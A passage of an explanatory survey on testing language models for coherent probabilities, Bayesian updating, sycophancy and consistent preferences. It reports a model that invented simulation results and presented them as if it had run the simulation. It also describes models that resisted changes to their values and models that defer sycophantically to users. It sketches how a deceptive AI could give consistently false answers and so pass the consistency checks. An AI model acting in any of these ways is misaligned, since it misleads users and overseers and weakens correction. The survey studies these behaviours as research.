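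One study tested whether Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human, evaluates equivalent positions consistently. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win. The program's evaluations usually stayed about the same, but in rare cases its estimate of a player's winning chances changed by up to 69%. A search aimed at finding failures found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did. So a system can be superhuman at its task and still contradict itself in ways a beginner can spot, though the contradictions take more work to find as they become rarer.

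The same approach works for decisions. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, the criminal records of 1,560 suspects and asked whether to grant bail. In 78 cases it refused bail on the original record but granted it when they made the record worse.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked whether such failures predict accuracy. They tested language models on ten rules of probability, using questions about real events whose outcomes were already known. Overall, forecasters that broke the rules more also had worse Brier scores, but the correlation varied widely between rules. One rule was that the probability of P, multiplied by the probability of Q given P, must equal the probability of both. Violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error on questions from forecasting websites. For the rule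 that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, the correlation was 0.60 on those questions and −0.36 on questions generated from news articles.

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten rules. For example, its probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 1, and rewording a question never changes its answer. It fails the other three: the multiplication rule (0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5), a longer version of that rule, and a rule about adding up the probabilities of exclusive events. This may be why violations of those three rules had the highest correlations with error on the news questions, from 0.63 to 0.75. An evaluator should choose rules that a forecaster can't satisfy by ignoring the question.

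Paleka and colleagues have also published 3,000 checks on questions about events up to 2028, so that evaluators can compare forecasters years before the outcomes are known. This use assumes that coherence and accuracy will remain linked in later systems. The link exists partly because better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate, and it may weaken once developers train models to pass the checks.

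### What a contradiction proves

Fluri and colleagues argue that if answers are inconsistent, at least one of them must be wrong. This is plain for yes-or-no answers. A probability is harder to call wrong, since an event given 40% may or may not happen, but inconsistent probabilities can be adjusted so that they score better whatever happens. Adjusting the three stock probabilities from the worked example by 1.1 points each lowers the sum of their squared errors by about 0.0004, whether the return lands in the first range, the second range or neither.

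Potash found that when a model's direct answer and its implied average were far apart, the direct answer was two to five times as far from the truth as when they agreed, so a large gap is a useful warning. But the gap doesn't show which of the two is less accurate. The implied average was usually more accurate for Gemini 3.8 Flash and usually less accurate for Claude Haiku 5.5.

Removing a contradiction also doesn't necessarily make a forecaster better. Paleka and colleagues built a program that asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusted the answers to fit one rule. The forecasts obeyed that rule more closely, but they didn't reliably become more accurate or more consistent with other rules. The guaranteed improvement applies to the total over a set of linked questions and may be tiny, as it was in the stock example. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question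 alongside its opposite, large failures on opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of cases, but large failures on paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

Passing every check proves much less than failing one. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. The forecaster's probabilities are all 0 or 1 and fit together perfectly. Something similar happened when Dragonevskiy trained small models against a program that searched for Dutch books. The largest, with seven billion parameters, had close to zero incoherence and near-total confidence on most questions.

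A dishonest forecaster can also pass consistency checks. Fluri and colleagues suggest that these checks might expose lies, because they assume consistency is easier when telling the truth. This is often true of people, who have to remember what they said. But suppose an AI system wants a dam approved and believes there is a 10% chance that it will fail. It could answer every question from a false distribution that puts the chance at 1%. Its answers about floods, repair costs and insurance claims would all be consistent, and no Dutch book would exist. Asking in separate sessions makes this harder only if the sessions can't independently arrive at the same false distribution, and a simple fixed rule for distorting the numbers would let them do so.

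Forecasts that influence events cause a different problem. A forecast that a bank will fail can start a run on it, and a forecast that the bank is sound can prevent one, so either could be accurate once announced. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't allow for this.

### Is there one believer behind the answers?

A Dutch book against a single agent shows that the agent's probabilities conflict. But a bettor can also profit from two bookmakers who are each coherent, if one's odds imply a 60% chance that a horse will win and the other's imply 50%. It is an open question whether separate sessions with a language model are more like one bookmaker or several, and the answer affects how to interpret conflicting probabilities across sessions.

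Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, argue that the rules of coherence don't apply to every model. A false belief is defective, but a model trained only to predict text is working correctly when it reproduces the text's contradictions. Training a model to be truthful may give it states that aim at truth, and the rules would then apply. Dragonevskiy gives a mathematical version of the point about prediction. If half the writers in the training text assert a claim, half deny it, and the two groups write in slightly different styles, a perfect predictor might give the claim 60% when asked in one style and 40% when asked in the other. Each answer correctly predicts what a writer using that style would say, but a bettor could profit by buying at 40 and selling at 60.

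It is also unclear which number counts as the model's degree of belief. Hofweber and colleagues define it as the probability of an assenting reply divided by the combined probability of assenting and dissenting replies. Li and colleagues' next-word measurement, which is close to this definition, made Qwen3.8-27B look far less coherent than the model's written numbers did. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, warn that even if models have degrees of belief, the usual experiments may not track them.

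In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) test whether assuming that a model has beliefs helps to predict what it does. They took 500 cases in each of three areas, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, and asked a model 16 differently worded questions about each case, some asking for a probability and some for a decision. They then used some of the answers to estimate a single hidden number for each case, and used that number to predict the other answers. This worked well for the most capable models, for which the written probability alone supplied over 90% of the predictive power, but much less well for weaker ones. People's probabilities don't add up either, but their beliefs still help us predict a good deal.

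To compare sessions, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers on a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Sessions that reasoned differently had to some extent formed different beliefs, so some of the conflict between them is disagreement, like that between the two bookmakers.

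That can't be the main explanation for GPT-OSS-120B, which gave the same answers almost every time. Its answers still didn't fit together until Andrews and Sarkar asked for all 14 in one session. One interpretation is that the model has no ready-made distribution and works one out only when the questions appear together. Another is that it has one but reports it unevenly. The betting test can't distinguish between these interpretations, because in a single session the model could also use simple arithmetic to make the numbers add up, whether or not they matched any distribution it had.

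An evaluator can test a model the way people will use it, without deciding whether its separate sessions amount to a single believer. A company that combines forecasts from thousands of separate sessions is harmed by conflicts between them either way, so it needs a test that uses separate sessions. That test would find inconsistencies in GPT-OSS-120B's answers, while a test that asked all the questions together would find almost none.

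## Testing how beliefs change with evidence

A model's probabilities can be consistent with one another at every moment and still change incorrectly with new evidence. To test this, an evaluator compares the model's probability for a claim before and after giving the model a piece of evidence.

Bayes' rule is easier to use here in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4, and 50% means odds of 1. The rule then becomes a single multiplication:

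odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. In the screening example, the odds of cancer start at 1/99. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 10 (90% divided by 9%), so the odds rise to 10/99, which is a probability of about 9.2%, as before.

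The same evidence always multiplies the odds by the same factor, but the change in percentage points depends on the starting point. A positive test raises one woman's probability of having the condition from 1% to 9% and another's from 50% to 91%. Researchers therefore often measure changes in the logarithm of the odds, which equally strong evidence always shifts by the same amount.

### When the evaluator knows how strong the evidence is

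To find the ideal answer, an evaluator needs a starting probability and a likelihood ratio. The evaluator can either supply them or ask the model for its own. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tried both in *From Prompts to Posteriors*.

The researchers' ProteinWorld test uses five invented worlds, each with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The names are made up so that knowledge of real proteins doesn't help. The prompt gives the model all the information it needs, including the starting probabilities and the exact formulas linking each class to its results. The model then chooses experiments one at a time and states its probabilities after each result. Their other test is a game of Twenty Questions about animals. Because this game has no agreed likelihoods, the researchers asked the model how well each answer fitted each animal and checked whether its overall beliefs followed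 from those judgements.

Without step-by-step reasoning, none of the five open models tested updated accurately in either game. By the end, the models gave the true answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal agent that chose its own experiments. Three of the models had a reasoning mode. With it on, they came close to the exact posteriors in ProteinWorld, and Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal agent. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic slips.

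A harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula for the likelihoods, so the model must estimate them by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, recognised this but had no way to run a simulation, so it invented results and reported them as if it had run one. Once Filbry and colleagues let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and again matched the ideal agent. An evaluator who withheld Python would have measured a large distance from Bayes that disappears in ordinary use. The invented results are arguably a more serious safety fault than the inaccurate probabilities, but the distance score would be the same if the model had made an honest mistake.

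### Predictable changes of mind

Evaluators can rarely calculate exactly how much a piece of evidence should change an AI system's beliefs. They can still test how it updates by using the martingale property, which is that a rational agent does not expect its confidence to rise or fall on average. If it expected to be more confident later, it would already have a reason to be more confident now.

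More precisely, the changes the agent expects must average out to zero. Before the screening test, the ideal agent gives a woman a 1% chance of having cancer. There is a 9.81% chance that the test will be positive and raise this to 9.17%, and a 90.19% chance that it will be negative and lower it to 0.11%:

0.0981 × 9.17% + 0.9019 × 0.11% ≈ 1%

The agent knows that a small fall is much more likely than a rise, but the rise would be large enough to balance it.

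He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this property into a test. They collected a model's starting belief and its later change of belief on many questions, then fitted a straight line:

change in belief = constant + M × starting belief

For a rational agent, the slope M should be zero. A positive slope means high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which the researchers call entrenchment. If M is 0.1, a belief that starts at 80% rises 4 points more than one that starts at 40%. A negative slope suggests over-reaction to new information.

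The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, opinions from a Reddit debating forum, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. A separate judge model read the reasoning and estimated the belief expressed at each step. When the models reasoned alone rather than debating a copy of themselves, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. It averaged 0.037 per step for forecasts and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions. Instructions to think critically barely reduced the slope. On the forecasting questions, steeper slopes were associated with less accurate forecasts.

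Those models were mostly elaborating on their own first impressions. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when new data arrive. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose batches of laboratory experiments, for instance to find the best conditions for a chemical reaction, and received real results from existing datasets. A judge model estimated the probability each model assigned to each ingredient being in the best combination. Here the slope was negative, whether or not the prompt named the chemicals. The models over-reacted to the data, and their beliefs moved most after the first results.

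To reach this finding, the researchers had to correct an error in the test itself. Suppose a model's belief stays at 50% but the judge first misreads it as 60%. If the second reading is accurate, the belief will appear to have fallen. If the first reading is too low, the belief will appear to have risen. Random misreadings therefore produce a negative slope even when the model updates its beliefs correctly. Akke and colleagues simulated a perfect Bayesian agent, added such misreadings, and got a slope of −0.035. Their correction uses the reading from one step earlier, whose error is unrelated to the errors in the later change. This brought the slope to 0.002, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same kind of noise would have lowered the slopes that He and colleagues measured, so it can't explain why theirs were positive.

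The correction doesn't deal with badly calibrated starting beliefs. Suppose a forecaster gives each of a set of claims a 90% chance of being true, but only 60% of them are. When the answers come out, the forecaster's beliefs will move to 100% or 0% and average 60%. Anyone who knew the forecaster's record could have predicted this average fall of 30 points, even though each update was correct. Akke and colleagues found that the beliefs they extracted were overconfident, but couldn't tell whether the models or the judge were responsible. This overconfidence may explain some of the apparent over-reaction. A model whose beliefs never change also has a slope of exactly zero, so a good score doesn't prove that a model responds to evidence.

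Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, avoided both the judge and the calibration problem by using a model's own answers as the evidence. They had Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly while seeing its earlier answers, and read the probability of each option directly from the model. These probabilities shouldn't drift on average, because the answers are sampled from them. In the experiment, the probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Showing the model five answers sampled in advance removed most of the drift.

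In 2024, Falck, Wang and Holmes found violations of the martingale property on artificial tasks and concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general. Kim and colleagues argue that the violation is largely temporary for ordinary questions. They acknowledge that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property.

### Sycophancy as updating too far

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answers towards what the user seems to believe. It is the clearest case in which departure from Bayesian updating measures a safety fault, because the model agrees with the people who most need correcting. For example, a sycophantic model may tell a patient who wrongly believes that a lump is harmless that it probably is. But a user's opinion is also evidence, so a model isn't necessarily wrong to change its answer after hearing it.

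Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 70%. A user who is right 60% of the time, on true and false claims alike, says that it is false. If the claim is true, the user had a 40% chance of saying this, and if it is false, a 60% chance. The likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.6, or 2/3, and the calculation is

odds after = (0.7/0.3) × (2/3) ≈ 1.56

which is a probability of about 61%. A fall from 70% to 61% is therefore not a fault. If the model falls to 35%, it has gone 26 points too far. It has treated the user as someone who is right about 81% of the time.

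Many sycophancy tests count how often a model changes its answer when the user disagrees, so they would mark both falls as faults. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate the two. The researchers asked models how likely a negotiation was to end in a deal, whether an action was moral, and whether a culture would accept it. Each question came with a piece of evidence and had three versions: one with no opinion, one with a named third person's opinion, and one with the same opinion presented as the user's.

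The descriptive metric is the shift in log-odds between these versions. The third person's opinion serves as a control because it should carry about as much information as the user's. Any extra shift when the user holds the opinion counts as sycophancy.

| Model | Shift when a third person holds the opinion | Extra shift when the user holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
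| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

An extra shift of 1.16 would raise a belief from 50% to 76%, while one of 0.07 would raise it only to 52%. The extra shift was statistically significant in all six models. For GPT-4o-mini, about four fifths of the total shift also appeared when the opinion was a third person's, so a test without that control would have greatly overstated the model's sycophancy.

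The normative metric measures whether a user's opinion moves a model closer to Bayes' rule or further away. Atwell and colleagues asked each model for its prior and for the probability of the evidence if the outcome did or didn't occur, then calculated the posterior those numbers imply. They compared this ideal with the posterior the model stated, with and without the user's opinion. When Claude Haiku 4.5 already rated an outcome too likely, a push from the user raised its typical error by about 3 points. When it rated the outcome not likely enough, the push lowered its error by about 9 points. The researchers regard this improvement as an accident, since the model got closer to the right number for a bad reason.

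This ideal is the posterior given only the original evidence, so the metric gives the user's opinion no weight. In the worked example, the ideal would stay at 70%, and the correct fall to 61% would count as a 9-point error. The descriptive metric is a better guide to whether a model gives the user special treatment, though it can't show whether the model gives everyone's opinion too much weight.

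Among other remedies, the researchers also tried correcting the models' priors using known outcomes, then multiplying the odds of each posterior by the same factor as the odds of its prior. If the correction lowers a prior from 80% to 60%, the odds fall from 4 to 1.5, so a posterior of 90% falls to 77%. Adjusting both reduced the average distance from Bayes' rule but hardly changed the amount of sycophancy. Correcting the priors alone increased the average distance.

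The researchers also trained the smallest Llama model towards its own most Bayesian answers, using two methods. Both reduced its distance from Bayes' rule and the extra weight it gave to the user. But with one of them, supervised fine-tuning, the total shift towards the user's opinion fell from 1.16 to 0.78 when the researchers asked for each probability once, and rose from 0.51 to 0.77 when they asked five times. The trained model gave less extra weight to the user but followed third parties much more.

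### What a less sycophantic model may lose

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that deferring to users is part of a broader process in which a model revises its answers using whatever information its prompt contains. They gave Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, then added a sentence endorsing a wrong answer and varied its source.

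The models followed experts and textbooks more often than they followed the user, and the user more often than an unnamed acquaintance. They also followed a source more often when the prompt said it had been more accurate in the past. When a user and a professor backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the professor. Their behavior changed little when only a private grader, and not the user, would see the answer. If the models were mainly seeking the user's approval, they should have deferred less in that case.

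The researchers then added questions that the models had got wrong, with the user or a credible source endorsing the right answer. Across both kinds of question, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's suggestion 27% of the time. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 would look far better on an ordinary sycophancy test, but it also adopted few of the credible sources' suggestions. It may have been more confident in its original answers, and so harder to persuade.

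Comparing each model with and without added instructions rules out that explanation. Shapira and colleagues added instructions against sycophancy that mentioned only the user, and the models became less willing to follow credible sources as well as the user. The two reductions were closely correlated, at 0.87 for the four frontier models.

They also looked for a shared mechanism inside two small open models. They found the 1,000 weights (out of billions) whose removal should most reduce sycophantic answers without disturbing ordinary ones, and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic, even on new questions and wording, and kept nearly all of their general ability. But they also accepted fewer correct corrections from experts, reference works and tools. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from credible sources, about a third of the selected weights were the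 same.

An evaluator who reports only a sycophancy score could therefore reward stubbornness. A developer who trained on that score might get a model that is harder to mislead but also harder to correct, which is a safety problem too. To follow Bayes' rule, the model should instead give less weight to unsupported claims while still updating on well-supported ones.

### A Bayesian reader as a test of wording

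The ideal agent can also take the place of the person reading a model's answer. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) defines rhetorical misalignment as a loss caused by how an AI presents its information. It compares the payoff a real reader gets with the payoff a rational Bayesian reader would get from the same text.

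Suppose a treatment works for 70% of patients, success is worth 10 points, failure is worth −10, and declining treatment is worth 0. A rational reader accepts the treatment because its expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points. If the AI truthfully writes only that the treatment fails 30% of patients, and this frightens a real reader into declining, the reader loses 4 points on average.

The researchers looked for such harm by giving US medical licensing questions to 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. Participants answered, read an AI's analysis, and could then change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, but an average of 2.81% of responses across the eight models changed from right to wrong. Even when the AI's own answer was correct, 5.6% of initially correct responses became wrong, compared with 10.3% when it was incorrect. One participant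 abandoned a correct answer after focusing on a single phrase in the analysis. Participants' explanations suggest that wording played a part, but the researchers couldn't measure how much because they didn't hold the information constant.

To isolate the effect of wording, Cheng and colleagues had each AI present the same set of facts. They replaced the human readers with two versions of the language model DeepSeek-V3.1, one told to reason like a Bayesian and the other told to show human biases. When the larger AIs presented the facts, the two readers' accuracy differed by at most 1 percentage point. When the three smallest AIs did, the Bayesian reader was about 3 to 6 points more accurate.

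A rational reader would do equally well with any wording of the same information. The simulated rational reader got 94% of questions right when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the text and 75% when one of the small models did. Either some facts were lost in the rewriting or the wording also affected the simulated reader. The gap between the two readers therefore doesn't isolate the effect of misleading language.

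### When nobody knows how reliable the evidence is

The worked example depended on knowing that the user is right 60% of the time. In most conversations neither the evaluator nor the model knows this, and the ideal answer varies enormously with the assumption:

| How often the user is right | Ideal belief after the user rejects a 70% claim |
|---|---|
| 50% | 70% |
| 60% | 61% |
| 70% | 50% |
| 81% | 35% |
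| 90% | 21% |

A model that falls to 35% may be sycophantic, or it may have reasonably assumed that someone who bothers to object knows the subject. The right assumption also depends on the topic, since users usually know more about their own symptoms than about the cause.

When a claim is rejected repeatedly, another unknown is how independent the rejections are. If three independent people, each right 60% of the time, reject the claim, the ideal belief falls from 70% to 41%. If one such person rejects it three times without adding a reason, the belief should fall to about 61% after the first rejection and stay close to that. Real conversations often fall somewhere in between, as when a user says that a friend agrees.

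The evaluator could ask the model how reliable it thinks the user is and calculate the ideal update from its reply. This tests coherence, but a sycophantic model could pass by overrating the user as 81% reliable and then lowering its confidence in its own answer to 35%, as that rating implies it should.

In one experiment, Shapira and colleagues stated the source's reliability in the prompt, but this doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the model has to decide whether to believe the statement. Most models followed a lookup tool's answer nearly as often when a user merely reported it as when they called the tool themselves. A model also has to decide whether to believe a user who passes on a professor's opinion, so some of Opus 5's reluctance to follow "credible" sources could be justified suspicion.

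Shapira and colleagues use Bayes' rule to judge whether an update is warranted, and rely on clear cases, such as an unsupported false claim or a reliable correction. An evaluator can also change something that has no bearing on the truth, such as whether the user will see the answer. An ideal agent's beliefs would not shift in response, however reliable the user is, so any consistent shift is a fault.

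## Testing choices against expected utility

An evaluator who doesn't know a model's utilities can still test its choices against expected utility theory, using a representation theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. If an agent's preferences obey four axioms, those preferences maximise the expected value of some utility function.

### The four axioms

| Axiom | What it requires | How to test it |
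|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent | Offer each pair in both orders and look for a stable answer |
| Transitivity | An agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C | Offer all three pairs and look for a cycle |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Raise the chance of A in the gamble and look for the point where the agent switches from B |
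| Independence | Mixing two options with the same chance of a third does not change which is better | Shrink both options' chances by the same factor and ask again |

Completeness is the hardest axiom to test, because a model that must reply "A" or "B" will name one whether or not it has a preference. Philosophers also dispute whether rationality requires completeness.

Someone whose preferences violate transitivity can lose money through a series of trades called a money pump. If they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, they might pay a cent to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. They would then have C again, but three cents less.

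People often violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Offered $3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of $4,000, many take the sure money. Offered a 25% chance of $3,000 or a 20% chance of $4,000, many of the same people choose the chance at $4,000. The second choice is the same as the first, except that both probabilities are divided by four. If the utility of $0 is set to zero, preferring the sure money means that $3,000 has more than 80% of the utility of $4,000. A 25% chance of $3,000 then has a higher expected utility than a 20% chance of $4,000, so no utility function fits both choices.

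### Contradictory shopping

An evaluator can also test choices without any gambles. Suppose a model has 10 to spend on apples and bread:

| Prices | What it buys | Cost | Cost of the other basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples 1, loaves 2 | 2 apples, 4 loaves | 10 | 8 |
| Apples 2, loaves 1 | 4 apples, 2 loaves | 10 | 8 |

The first time, the model could have bought the second basket and had 2 left over, so it seems to prefer the first basket. The second time, it seems to prefer the second basket for the same reason, which contradicts the first choice. In 1967, the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases fits some utility function that always values more goods above fewer if and only if the set contains no contradictions of this kind, including those that arise through longer chains of purchases.

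Afriat's efficiency index measures how bad the contradictions are. The evaluator shrinks every budget by the same factor and ignores any basket the smaller budget could not have bought. The index is the largest factor at which the contradictions disappear, so a perfectly consistent shopper scores 1. If the budgets here shrink from 10 to 9, each rejected basket still costs less than the budget and the contradiction remains. At 8, each rejected basket costs exactly the budget, so the model could be indifferent between the two baskets. The index is 0.8, meaning the model's choices make sense if it wastes up to 20% of its money.

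A model can get a high score by following a simple rule. For example, one that always spends half its budget on each good scores exactly 1, whatever the prices. The prices also have to vary in a way that makes it possible for the model to fail. If both goods become more expensive and the budget stays the same, the model can no longer afford the old basket, so its new choice can't contradict the old one.

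In 2023, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 this kind of test, asking it to make budget decisions about risk, time, other people and food. The model was more consistent than human subjects, but its score depended on how they worded the choices. In 2024, Raman and colleagues released STEER, which divides economic rationality into many small skills and produces a report card for each model.

Later benchmarks include more kinds of tests, which can make an overall score hard to interpret. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines psychological questionnaires, logic problems, economic choices and games. Its game theory section counts defection in a single prisoner's dilemma as rational, while its collective rationality section rewards cooperation when the game repeats indefinitely. Game theory can justify both standards,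 but a model that is simply cooperative will look irrational in the first section and rational in the second.

### When noise looks like irrationality

Language models often give different answers to the same question. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and A over C 80% of the time. The ranking A, B, C explains all three rates, because the model usually picks the higher-ranked option. But an evaluator who asks each question only once can see either of two cycles:

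A over B, B over C, C over A: 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.098

B over A, C over B, A over C: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.072

Together they appear 17% of the time. Asking each question 11 times and taking the majority answer cuts this to under 2%.

Repeating the questions doesn't always help, though. Suppose the model switches between three rankings, using A-B-C for 40% of questions, B-C-A for 30% and C-A-B for 30%. It again picks A over B and B over C 70% of the time each, but now it picks C over A 60% of the time. The majority answers form a cycle even though every ranking the model used was transitive. An evaluator has to decide which kinds of randomness are acceptable before calling a model irrational.

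*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied three such standards. The researchers showed five models pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was morally worse. Each sentence described a violation of one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical safety, which gives 21 pairs of principles. They tested each model on all 21 pairs at six levels of severity and in both orders, for 12 sets of pairs per model and 60 in all. They read the models' probabilities for each answer directly, so sampling noise can't explain the failures to meet the standards.

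| Standard | Sets that met it, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| One ranking, which the model follows at least half the time on every pair | 36 |
| One ranking, which it follows at least 90% of the time on every pair | 8 |
| A mixture of transitive rankings | 13 |

Thirty-six sets is far more than chance would produce, since a model that chose at random in each of the 21 pairs would produce a consistent ranking in about one set in 400. GPT-5.2 did best, meeting the first standard in 10 of its 12 sets and the second in 6.

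However, swapping the two descriptions changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs in one order and the second least bad in the other, and most of the other principles also moved to the opposite end of the ranking. A bias towards one position can produce this result by itself. If a questionnaire always presents the principles in the same order, a model that always picks the first option will appear to rank them with perfect consistency, and will reverse its ranking when the evaluator swaps the options.

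When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over its 12 sets, four of the five models met both the first and third standards, and their rankings were nearly identical. The four included Gemini 2.5 Flash, although none of its individual sets had met the third standard. An evaluator who looked only at the averages would have missed such failures and reported that these models shared a rational moral hierarchy.

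### Measuring position bias

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments described by their expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. In one test the two investments were identical. A model without position bias would pick each label half the time and score 1, and a model that always picked the same label would score 0. Nine of the twelve scored below 0.1.

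To separate this bias from real preferences, Buchanan and Foster showed each pair of different investments in both orders. Suppose a model's internal score for investment X is 1 point higher than for Y, and the label A adds 3 points to whichever option has it. Option A then leads by 4 points when it is X and by 2 when it is Y. The model would usually answer "A" both times, but half the difference between the two leads is 1, which recovers the preference for X.

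After this correction, every model preferred an investment with both a higher return and a lower risk, and between 86% and 100% of the three-way comparisons were transitive. These scores exclude the bias, but it still affects the answers of a model that is asked only once, as a user would normally ask it. Buchanan and Foster think the bias does little economic harm, because it changes the choice only when the options are nearly equal in value. Wasson and colleagues' results suggest that the options in moral choices may be close enough for the bias to matter often.

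The models also changed how strongly they preferred one investment to another when a third, clearly worse one was added as an option. Buchanan and Foster count this as a failure of independence, by which they mean the independence of irrelevant alternatives, not von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom.

All twelve models were averse to risk, by amounts that varied nearly fourfold. Buchanan and Foster estimated a number β for each model in the formula

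value = return − β × (return² + standard deviation²)

One investment might have a 10% return and a standard deviation of 30%, and another 15% and 45%. With Qwen 3 8B's β of 0.0031, their expected utilities are 6.9 and 8.0, so the model should choose the second. With Ministral 3 8B's β of 0.0114, they are −1.4 and −10.7, so that model should choose the first. Expected utility theory permits any attitude to risk, so neither model is irrational. But a bank that replaced one model with the other could change its investment policy without meaning to.

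### Recovering a model's utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to work out what models value in general. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and a devastating asteroid impact. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer, and required a one-letter answer. They asked most questions ten times, presented the outcomes in both orders, and chose new pairs where the ranking was least certain.

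To turn the answers into utilities, they assumed that an outcome's utility varies randomly around an average μ with a variance σ². The chance that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50% and 1 into 84%. If x and y have average utilities of 1.5 and 0.5, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should prefer x 84% of the time. A computer finds the averages and variances that best match the observed answers. If they also predict answers that the researchers held back, a single scale of utilities explains the model's choices well.

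The fit improved as models became more capable, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of three-way comparisons formed a cycle. The researchers then tested whether the utilities followed expected utility theory. They estimated the utility of a gamble from the model's choices, as they had for ordinary outcomes, and compared it with the average utility of the gamble's possible results. For example, if $100 has a utility of 2 and nothing has a utility of −1, a fifty-fifty gamble between them should have a utility of 0.5. If the utility estimated from the model's choices is 0.3, the error is 0.2.

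Larger models had a lower average error, including when they had to supply the probabilities themselves. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should be the average of the utilities of individual Democrats winning, weighted by their chances. On these questions, the error correlated at about −0.68 with a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

Larger models also acted more as if they valued some situations as means to others. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

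The fitted utilities included some that few people would endorse:

- GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life.
- It valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and that of other AI systems above that of some people.
- Most models had similar political preferences, which leaned left by US standards.
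- Larger models were more opposed to having their values changed in future.

Larger models were also more averse to gaining power by coercion, which was one reassuring trend. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that AI systems already have value systems, and that developers need to examine and reshape those values directly.

### How solid are the utilities?

The ten-to-one exchange rates aren't answers that GPT-4o gave. The researchers inferred them by fitting a curve to the utility of saving N people from each group:

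U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Here a measures how strongly the model's choices depend on the number of lives, and b measures how strongly they favour the group. If two groups have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^(difference in b / a). If b differs by 0.46, one life in the favoured group is worth 1.6 in the other when a is 1, and 10 when a is 0.2. A model whose choices depend only weakly on the number of lives will therefore appear to have extreme exchange rates, even if its bias towards a group is mild.

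The wording of the question also matters. Choosing between two "implied states of the world" need not mean choosing whom to rescue, since the question doesn't include the condition that choosing one group means letting the other die.

Position bias is another source of doubt. When GPT-4o had no strong preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever order the options came in, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference and count it as a fifty-fifty preference, which made their fitted utilities much better at predicting choices. But the investment example shows that a model can answer "A" both times while slightly preferring one option. Wasson and colleagues also found that averaging over orders can create a consistent ranking that no individual set of answers had.

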